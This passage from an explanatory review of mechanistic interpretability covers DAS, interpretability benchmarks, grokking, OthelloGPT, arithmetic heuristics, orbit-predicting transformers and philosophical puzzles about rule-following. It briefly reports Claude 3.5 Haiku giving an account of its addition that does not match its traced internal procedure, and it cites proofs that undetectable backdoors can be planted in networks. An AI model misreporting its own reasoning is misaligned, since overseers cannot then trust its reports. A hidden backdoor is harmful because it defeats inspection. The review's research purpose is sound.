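The variable is there, but it lies along a direction that combines both units. The combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals x₁ (apart from rounding). Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) looks for such directions. If r_base and r_source are the lists of activations from the two runs, and the rows of a matrix Q are the directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, DAS replaces the base activations with

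r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The first term keeps everything in the base except what lies along the chosen directions, and the second fills that gap from the source. In the example, Q is the single row (0.94, 0.34). The base activations (−0.34, 0.94) have the value 0 along it and the source activations (0.60, 1.28) have the value 1. The swap therefore adds one copy of (0.94, 0.34) to the base, giving (0.60, 1.28). These sum to 1.88, and the network answers true as predicted.

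To find Q in a real network, DAS starts from random directions. It then makes many swaps, adjusting Q in small steps to make the predicted answer more probable after each swap, while the network's own weights stay fixed. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) write the quantity DAS minimises as the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the predicted answer.

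Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a network that takes four items w, x, y, z and outputs whether "w equals x" has the same truth value as "y equals z". It found directions for the two intermediate comparisons with an IIA of 100%. A second network classified whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word. There, DAS found what appeared to be a variable for whether the first sentence's word implies the second's, as "dog" implies "mammal", also with 100% IIA. Closer analysis showed that the directions stored the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. So more than one description of what a network stores can be compatible with perfect IIA.

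### The price task in a real language model

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended DAS to also learn how many directions each variable needs, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. Alpaca answered the price question correctly 85% of the time. The researchers tested four candidate algorithms that each solve the task perfectly.

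| Candidate | Variable tested | Highest IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | "above L" | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both limits | "above L" and "below U" | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | the midpoint of L and U | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Interval | L and U stored together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The midpoint algorithm answers yes if the price is no further from the midpoint than half the distance between L and U. With L=5, U=10 and a price of 7, the midpoint is 7.5 and the price is 0.5 away, within the permitted 2.5, so the answer is yes. Because all four candidates give the same answers, checking whether answers are correct could not have distinguished them. The interventions favoured the first two, which are compatible because the first is a less detailed version of the second. Where the search succeeded, each variable took up only 5–10% of the dimensions.

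A search this flexible might find the same structure in any network. To test this, Wu and colleagues ran it on an untrained network of the same size and got an IIA of up to 0.69, about the same as always predicting the most common label. That apparent success fell to zero when they changed the prompts. In Alpaca, by contrast, directions learned for one price range worked equally well for another, and IIA was still 0.83 after they changed the required answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False".

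A low IIA doesn't rule a candidate out. The network may store the variable in a form that straight directions can't capture, or the search may have found a poor solution. If all the candidates are wrong, the search can't produce a better one.

### Effects that come from the search itself

DAS chooses directions because they produce the predicted output, so it may find directions that can change the network's output but that the network doesn't normally use. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this by comparing DAS with copying the whole state at the same place, which involves no learning. They tested one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on pairs of movie reviews with opposite sentiment. Copying the whole final state changed the model's preference between "terrible" and "great" by exactly as much as changing the review did. Copying only the component along the direction DAS had learned changed it 2.98 times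 as much.

Part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole state if the other parts have the opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of parts at right angles to each other approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so here the rest of the state must contribute about −1.98. The usual DAS objective always favors a larger effect, so it selects directions whose effect exceeds that of the whole state. When they changed the objective to target the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

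DAS also produced effects where the network itself seemed to have none. At 4,630 places in the networks, copying the whole state had no clearly positive effect, even in combination with another part of the same layer. DAS produced a significant effect at 4,300 of them, although most of these effects were small. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of whole-state copying next to every learned effect, which takes only a few extra runs per pair of inputs. IIA alone can hide the problem because it gives the same score to two interventions that both produce every correct answer, even if one shifts the output much further.

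### What a researcher needs beforehand

All of these methods require access to the model's internals, and they differ in what else a researcher has to supply.

| Method | Needed in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A property to look for and labelled examples | How well the activations reveal the property |
| Ablation or patching | A task, a measure of the output and, for patching, pairs of inputs | The effect of each component tested |
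| Circuit search | The same, plus a size limit or threshold | A set of components and connections |
| Sparse autoencoder or attribution graph | Many recorded activations and an extra network trained on them | Active features, and links between them for one prompt |
| Causal abstraction with DAS | A candidate algorithm, pairs of inputs and places to search | Directions for each variable, and an IIA |

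*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the last approach "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for it. This approach gives the most direct evidence about a rule, but it can only test rules that someone has thought of. The other methods can suggest candidate rules. For example, a probe might show that a layer contains the midpoint of L and U, and an interchange intervention could then test whether the model uses it.

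### How the methods compare

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues compares methods on four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 with eight billion parameters. Its tasks include the sentences about Mary and John, two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

For circuits, the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and averages the scores' distance from 1. A perfect method would get 0, and random circuits get about 0.7. One version of EAP-IG did best overall. On Llama-3.1, it got 0.01 for the Mary and John sentences but 0.22 for difficult science questions. Patching every connection exactly did not reliably beat the estimates. For the Mary and John sentences, exact patching got 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, perhaps because it takes so much computation that the researchers had to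 use fewer examples. Exact patching also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are disabled together.

The second part of the benchmark asks how well each method finds a known variable. These are the IIA scores for Llama-3.1, in percent, at the best layer for each method:

| Method | Position of the correct choice | Country of a city | Carried digit in addition |
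|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 91 | 64 | 65 |
| Selected ordinary units | 73 | 59 | 58 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 65 | 57 | 55 |
| Whole state | 68 | 53 | 45 |

DAS usually came first, as expected, since it is the only method here that builds its directions specifically for the variable. More surprisingly, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary units. This is a real weakness, though the benchmark only tests variables that researchers already had in mind, not how useful the features are for discovering new ones.

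Every method had trouble finding the carried digit. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, copying the carry from the source into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32, because the source has nothing to carry. The methods found only faint signs of a carry variable in Llama-3.1, and their results for Gemma-2 were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may store the carry in a more complicated form, or may not compute one at all.

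Later methods have improved some of these scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that adding a nonlinear step to DAS raised the score for a city's country from 64% to 79%, but left the score for the carried digit at 65%. They caution that a sufficiently flexible method may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a method that learns features without a candidate algorithm and uses one only to select among them. This method often scores almost as high as DAS.

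### How far the methods reach on large models

Every search takes more computation in a larger model, and exact patching of all connections was already impractical for the larger models in MIB. *PLOT* (2026) speeds up the search by first narrowing down where a variable might be and then running DAS only there. On multiple-choice questions with the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2, this took 25 minutes, about a twentieth of the time of a full search, and kept most of the accuracy. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, but for models with seven billion or more, they mapped effects inside the network for only a few grammatical tasks or none.

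By mid-2024, researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters, and they have since adapted EAP-IG to find circuits for individual, complicated prompts. These methods can describe parts of what a large model does on a given input. Researchers still test complete rules mostly on short tasks like the price question, where they can write the candidate algorithms in a few lines.

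Another option is to train networks that are easier to search. In 2026, Gao and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero, which left much smaller circuits for each task. The resulting network performed worse and took much more computation to train. Larger networks of this kind balanced performance and readability better, but Barez and colleagues report that keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

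## Do networks contain compact rules or collections of heuristics?

A network that answers correctly might carry out one short procedure that covers every input, or it might add up many heuristics that each cover a few inputs, which researchers call a "bag of heuristics". The difference matters most on unfamiliar inputs, which no heuristic may cover. Researchers have looked for both in networks trained on tasks with known rules, including clock arithmetic, the board game Othello, ordinary arithmetic and planetary orbits.

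### Modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number P and keeping the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, where P = 12, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with P = 113, using 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible input pairs.

The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the other 70% of questions. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100%. This delayed change from memorising to generalising is called grokking.

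Nanda and colleagues then worked out the procedure that the network had learned:

1. Turn each number into an angle by storing a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/P and k is a whole number. Do the same for b.
2. Add the angles with the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)).
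4. Add up the scores for several values of k and pick the answer with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here that happens only if a+b−c is a multiple of P, which means c is the right answer. For example, if P = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, the sum is 7, so the right answer is 2.

| c | a+b−c | Score for k = 1 (w = 72°) | Score for k = 2 (w = 144°) | Total |
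|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The right answer leads by 0.69 with one wave and by 2.5 with two. Extra waves matter more when P is large. For P = 113, a single wave gives the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998, which is hard to tell from the right answer's score of 1. The trained network used five waves.

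The evidence for this procedure is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Replacing the outputs with that sum reduced the error on the test questions, so the unexplained 5% wasn't helping. The network also got worse when any of the five waves was removed, and improved when everything except them was removed. Nanda and colleagues could test the network on every possible question, which is impossible for most tasks.

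They used the five waves to examine earlier stages of training. Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised answers and did not use the waves. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually came to use the waves to answer the training questions, but test accuracy hardly changed. Test accuracy improved suddenly afterwards, when the memorised answers faded. A developer who watched only the test score would have seen little progress for thousands of passes, even though the general procedure was already forming.

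Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, drove this change. Without it or some other form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages complicated solutions), the networks did not grok. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit and a general one compete, and weight decay favours whichever produces the same outputs with smaller weights. The memorising circuit needs larger weights with every added example, while the general circuit does not. The explanation correctly predicted that a network can also "ungrok", or return to memorising, if training continues on too few examples.

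### A second procedure for the same sums

Other networks solve this task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the procedure above the Clock and found another, which they named the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply numbers that come from the two inputs, which attention heads can do. Zhong and colleagues removed this ability from a transformer by fixing its attention, then trained it on addition with P = 59.

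This network also placed the numbers around circles, but it then took the midpoint between the points for a and b. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the line's direction gives the answer. The further apart the two points are, the closer their midpoint is to the centre and the weaker the signal. The score for each possible answer is therefore

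|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

In the example with P = 5 and k = 1, the first factor is cos(36°) = 0.81. The right answer still has the highest score, but that score is 0.81 instead of 1.

A single Pizza fails when the two points are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. The network avoided this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that points far apart on one circle could be close together on another. Each circle alone was an unreliable heuristic. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one, accuracy was 32.8%, but it rose to 91.4% with three and 100% with all six.

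Stronger attention favoured the Clock procedure, and wider layers favoured the Pizza. Among the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy on held-out questions, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles, and for networks with two to four layers the figure was 6% to 12%. Some of the others used lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of them for later. So even on this simple task, most of the networks used procedures that nobody had fully worked out, although they had all learned the same rule, since they gave the same answers.

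### Othello

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal if the new disc and another of the player's discs enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, to predict the next move. The training data were lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play and included neither the board nor the rules. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the model predicted a legal move in 58,958 of 58,992 positions, or 99.94%.

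OthelloGPT's creators tested whether it keeps track of the board by training probes to read each square from its activations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that the probes' error rate was 26.2% on an untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one. But these probes were small neural networks, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a probe might compute the board state itself. Later researchers showed that simple linear probes are enough if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When they edited the activations to change a square, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This is good evidence that OthelloGPT computes the state of the board and uses it.

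It does not show how the model computes the board or gets from the board to a legal move. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found that individual units appeared to apply narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives this example: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is a reasonable guess because a disc played on A4 often captures a line along that row. It can be wrong if the move captured discs only along a column or a diagonal, and other units then have to outweigh it.

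Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting decision trees, at most four questions deep, to predict each unit's activation from the board. In the layer they called layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 units. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced the well-explained units in several layers with the trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed those units.

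They also disabled only the units that respond to a particular pattern of discs, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. For squares outside the middle of the board, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. So the units do roughly what their trees describe. But in the other 92.3% of cases the move kept at least 1% of its original probability, so the model must have other ways of detecting that the move is legal.

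A collection of narrow rules can still be exact. In Othello, lines run from the corner square A1 in three directions, and a move there can enclose between one and six of the opponent's discs along each line. That gives 3 × 6 = 18 patterns, and the move is legal exactly when A1 is empty and at least one pattern is present. A network that checked these conditions correctly would never be wrong about A1. A program could express the same rule much more briefly by using one loop for every square and direction. A transformer with eight layers can perform few loop iterations, so it has to make many checks in parallel, and these look like separate heuristics even if together they implement the full rule.

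Yuan and Søgaard repeated the original experiment with seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all of them predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Their internal representations of the game were also very similar. Yuan and Søgaard consider this similarity stronger evidence that the models learn the board than the earlier probes provided. It is weaker evidence of compact rules, because two models could represent the same board but use different heuristics to compute it. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, 2.8% to 6.2% of their predictions were wrong.

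OthelloGPT's behavior depended heavily on its training games. Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 140,000 real games by strong players. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Vafa and colleagues that this version might predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones led it to produce mostly invalid games. The version trained on random games handled identical boards consistently. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so a model can predict their games fairly well from common sequences without tracking the board.

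Even the version trained on random games becomes less reliable late in the game. Cao and colleagues found that when OthelloGPT samples moves from its own probabilities, the chance of an illegal move rises to 7.1% by move 58. The 99.94% figure counts only the model's top choice, so the two results are compatible.

Some game-playing networks do more than match patterns on the current board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess program. They found that it represents the best future moves internally and, in certain positions, relies heavily on these representations to choose its move.

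### Arithmetic in language models

In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models trained on general text do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics rather than a general algorithm. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) summarise the types of heuristic in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. Some respond when one of the numbers is in a certain range, others when the answer is in a certain range, and others to a remainder, such as whether the answer ends in 3. Each heuristic raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the model is correct if the right answer gets the highest total score.

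In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace a similar process in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another computed the last digit, using the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results and answered 95.

Neither the estimate nor the last digit is enough alone, but together they can give the exact answer. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so if the estimate is off by less than 5, the nearest number that ends in 5 must be the right answer. An estimate of 92, for example, gives 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away. This method also doesn't need a carried digit, which may be one reason Mueller and colleagues had so much trouble finding one in other language models.

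When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They suggested that the model learns to explain arithmetic from human explanations but has to develop its own way of calculating. Someone who relied on Claude's account would look for errors in the wrong place, such as sums with many carries instead of sums whose size is hard to estimate. A model that writes out its working can follow the school method, so the traced procedure applies only to answers that the model gives at once.

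Sasaki and colleagues studied a task where heuristics fail more often. They asked seven open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The obvious procedure is to convert both lengths to the same unit and compare them. On a logarithmic scale, this amounts to adding two differences:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units. The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using logarithms to base 10, the number difference is 1.96 and the unit difference is −2, so the margin is −0.04 and 1.2 m is larger.

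The models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was near zero. To find out why, Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly each model preferred one answer from different sets of cues. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, as the share of variation in its preference that each set explained:

| Cues | All questions | Questions with a margin near zero |
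|---|---|---|
| Margin | 69% | 2% |
| Each length in a common unit | 69% | 4% |
| Which number is larger, and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

The last set of cues uses only the direction of each difference. It explains the errors well because some questions with opposite answers have identical cues. If we change 110 cm to 130 cm, the first length becomes the longer one, but the first number is still larger and the first unit is still smaller. A model that relied only on these two cues would favor the same answer both times and be wrong once.

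The researchers also tested the cues inside the models with Distributed Alignment Search. At every layer they reported, swapping the directions for the number difference and the unit difference changed the answer as predicted more often than swapping the directions for the converted lengths. This search can produce effects of its own, so the agreement between the two kinds of evidence is more convincing than either alone. Sasaki and colleagues caution that they have not identified a unique mechanism. They also tested only short answers, so a model that reasons at length might convert the units correctly.

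The errors come from using rough versions of the two cues, the number difference and the unit difference. These add up to the exact margin, so a model that computed both precisely and weighted them equally would always be right.

### The inductive bias probe

Another way to look for a compact rule is to test whether a model applies it to a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does this with an inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes the model on a small set of new examples and checks how the model extends them to other inputs. Unlike the probes in the previous section, it doesn't read the model's activations.

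The researcher first specifies the state that should matter, such as the position of the discs in Othello. Vafa and colleagues also used a simpler case, in which a marker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and moves left or right. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The test then has four steps:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
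2. Fine-tune the model on 100 sequences with these labels.
3. Record its answers on other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of examples.

If the model relies on the state, it should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same state, because they must have the same label. It should often give different answers for two sequences that lead to different states, because their labels are independent. Vafa and colleagues measure each behavior on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

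On the five-position line, a transformer scored 0.48 for giving the same state the same answer and 0.68 for telling states apart, even though all of its predicted moves were legal. On Othello, a transformer trained on games scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same measures, while one that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello had therefore not made the transformer more likely to base its answers to new tasks on the board.

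Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason. Different boards can have the same set of legal moves, and the models tended to treat such boards as the same. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but that board frequently had the same legal moves as the true board. To predict legal moves, a model needs only enough information about the board to work those moves out.

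A network can contain information without using it for a new task, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the linear probes that could read almost every square from OthelloGPT. The models also differ, since those in Vafa and colleagues' experiment predicted legal moves only about 90% of the time.

### Nonsensical laws of gravity

The best-known use of the inductive bias probe concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. They wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between a planet and its sun is

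F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The model did poorly on the inductive bias probe, so Vafa and colleagues tested directly whether it had learned Newton's law. They fine-tuned it to predict forces, then used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. The formula was different each time. In one sample the force depended only on one of the masses, as cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and in another it was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The researchers also gave a simpler method the true masses, positions and velocities, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in every sample.

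The five results are good evidence that no single force law describes the model's predictions, as we would expect if it used a collection of heuristics. They don't show that the transformer contains five strange laws, because symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find even when the predictions don't follow any short formula. The results are weaker evidence about how the model predicts orbits, because it had to learn to predict forces as a new task. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them with a force, so a model could predict orbits well without representing forces at all.

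### Newton or Kepler?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued in *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026) that the failure came from three choices in the model's design, and they changed each one.

Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, like a word. The network therefore started training with no information about which intervals were adjacent. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had recovered only a blurred map of space. They used the coordinates themselves as inputs instead of tokens.

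This also let small errors build up as the model predicted one position after another, and its predictions could put a planet in the sun. Adding random noise to past positions during training made the model much more stable.

The third change was to limit how many past positions the model could see. A context of two positions is enough in principle. If the time between positions, Δt, is short, then

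next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the sun. By Newton's laws, the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. A model given only two positions can therefore predict the next one by computing the force, while a model given a hundred can also fit a curve through them.

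Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of information:

| Context | Force (R²) | Shape and orientation of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the short context represented the force almost perfectly, while the one with the long context represented the ellipse almost perfectly, including the lengths of its two axes. So two networks of the same type, trained on the same orbits, can have quite different internal descriptions.

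The ellipse-fitting model also predicted familiar orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two points. Someone choosing by test scores would therefore have picked the model without Newton's law.

They expect the force-based model to do better far outside its training data, but did not test this. It should have an advantage, for example, when a collision knocks a planet onto a new path. The force-based model can continue the motion from two positions after the collision, whereas a model that fits an ellipse to the last hundred positions would mix the old ellipse with the new one.

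The reply only partly answers Vafa and colleagues. Its simulations have one planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the pull on the planet depends only on the planet's position. The original experiment had up to ten planets per system and many different masses. The evidence also comes only from probes, so the network may not use the force it represents. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on new tasks, so we don't know whether the force-based model would pass the inductive bias probe.

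### Conditions that favoured a compact rule

Networks were more likely to learn a compact rule when it was hard to memorise answers or rely on common sequences. In modular addition, weight decay made it harder to store thousands of separate answers. Random Othello games had a similar effect because they vary too much for a model to rely on common sequences, which it can do with real games by strong players. Li and Webb's pattern puzzle, where a larger vocabulary made memorising harder, fits the same explanation.

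The network's architecture and inputs must also allow it to compute the rule. Attention made the Clock algorithm possible, and holding attention constant led to the Pizza algorithm. Splitting coordinates into unrelated tokens made distances hard to compute, so a law that depends on distance was hard to learn. OthelloGPT has eight layers, so it can't replay 60 moves one at a time, which may be why researchers have found so many parallel checks in it.

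A preference for compact rules does not determine which compact rule a network will learn. An ellipse and a force law are both compact, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which one the network learned depended on the length of the context.

These conditions come from studies of small networks and of tasks that researchers chose because a short rule exists. We know of no equivalent of cos(w(a+b−c)) for classifying skin lesions, and a large collection of heuristics may be the best that any network could learn for such a task.

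### When many heuristics are reliable

*The Heuristics Hypothesis* takes the strong position that networks contain only a bag of heuristics and need nothing more. It argues that networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. Addition shows how this could work. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99, but only 100 pairs of last digits. A model that has learned those 100 pairs and can estimate the sum to within 5 can add numbers it has never seen together.

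These cases suggest that heuristics are reliable together only if they meet three requirements. They must cover every input, as the 18 patterns do for a corner square in Othello. They must not all fail on the same inputs, which is why six Pizza circles work on inputs where one fails. They must also be precise enough to determine the answer when they disagree, unlike the rough cues for comparing lengths.

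A collection of heuristics that meets these requirements on one range of inputs may not meet them on another. If a model's estimates are off by up to 50 for larger numbers, about ten numbers with the right last digit fit each estimate, and the method that was exact for two-digit sums becomes a guess. The school method has no such limit if the model can carry out enough steps. Tests on two-digit sums would not distinguish the two methods, but someone who knows a model's heuristics can test it where they are likely to fail, for example on longer numbers or on lengths that are nearly equal.

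## Must a model follow a rule, and could several rules fit equally well?

Looking for the rule behind a model's behaviour assumes that one exists and that only one description of it is right. Every model trivially follows a rule, because its weights determine an output for each input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone can explain any answer by writing out every arithmetic step from input x to output y. This formally proves that f(x) = y, but the proof is very long and gives little idea of what the model will do with a different input.

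The substantive claim is that a much shorter rule, which a person could use, also describes the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the length of such an explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not depend on the number of inputs.

Nothing guarantees that a rule of this kind exists. Ten yes/no inputs have 1,024 possible combinations, so listing a function's yes/no answer for every combination takes 1,024 bits, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, so at most one function in 2²⁴, or about 17 million, has a description even that much shorter than the full list. Training does not pick functions at random, and Mingard and colleagues found a strong bias towards functions with short descriptions. A short rule is therefore much more likely than this count suggests, but researchers have to show that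 each model follows one.

### Plus, quus and grue

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a harder problem, which is whether anything makes it true that someone is following one rule and not another. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers below 57, and now answers 125 to "68 + 57". A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, quus:

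x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

All the person's past answers fit both functions. If they meant quus, the answer consistent with their past usage is 5. The sceptic asks what fact about the person shows that they did not mean quus.

Kripke considers several replies to the sceptic. One is that the person may have learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Another is that the person may have been disposed to answer 125 all along. But people are also disposed to make mistakes, and a disposition only determines what they will answer, not what they should answer. A third is that plus is simpler than quus, but simplicity helps to choose between hypotheses about a fact, and the sceptic denies that there is a fact. The solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein accepts that there is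 no such fact. On this view, people say that someone means plus when that person's answers agree with the community's often enough, and no deeper fact is needed.

Nelson Goodman described a related problem about prediction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, an emerald first examined after t will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue.

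Which rule is simpler depends on the vocabulary used to state it. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a time. Goodman also defines "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the artificial word. Goodman argues that people should prefer "green" because it has a longer record of use in successful predictions.

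Goodman's problem arises when several rules fit a network's training examples, and again when a researcher finds that several rules fit the network's answers. Symbolic regression, for example, prefers short formulas, but which formulas are short depends on the building blocks the user supplies.

### What access to the internals adds

Part of Kripke's problem does not arise for a trained network, because its weights determine an answer to "68 + 57" even if no one has entered the sum. A researcher can run the network to find that answer.

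A model's internals can also provide evidence about how it would behave on inputs that nobody has run. A network that computes quus must treat numbers differently once they reach 57, so something inside it must encode that distinction. A researcher who searches thoroughly and finds nothing of the kind has some reason to expect ordinary addition. However, a dishonest trainer could hide the distinction. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, for certain simple networks and under a standard cryptographic assumption, a trainer can plant a hidden trigger that no efficient test will detect, even with full access to the weights.

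Access to a network's weights is enough to work out its answers, but not to tell which of them are mistakes, because that depends on the rule people intended. For example, the two-round bracket procedure rejects `((()))`. This is an error if the intended rule is the nested rule, but correct if the intended rule allows brackets nested at most two deep, and the weights are the same in both cases. Kripke makes a similar point about calculating machines, where whether an output is a malfunction depends on what the designer intended.

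A researcher also has to decide which activations count as "true", which units belong together and how much detail to include, because the weights don't specify these. Different choices can lead to different explanations of the same network.

### Counting the explanations of one small network

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. A network small enough to build by hand shows how this can fail. It computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1:

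h₁ = ReLU(a + b),  h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1),  output = h₁ − 2h₂

The answer is true if the output is above 0.5.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two readings of the network fit all four inputs. If 1 and 2 both count as "true" for h₁, then h₁ computes "a or b", the second unit computes "a and b", and the output is true when h₁ is true and the second unit is false. If only 1 counts as "true", h₁ already computes XOR and the output just passes it on.

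An interchange intervention distinguishes the "or" reading from the XOR reading. When a researcher copies h₁ = 2 from the input 1, 1 into a run on 0, 0, the output becomes 2, which means true. This result fits the "or" reading, because "a or b" is now true and "a and b" is still false. It contradicts the XOR reading, which predicts false.

However, another explanation still fits, in which the network counts the ones, stores the count in both units together, and answers true if the count is 1. Swapping both units always produces the source's answer, as this algorithm predicts. The two remaining explanations contain the same information and barely conflict, so when identifiability fails, the explanations that fit do not always conflict.

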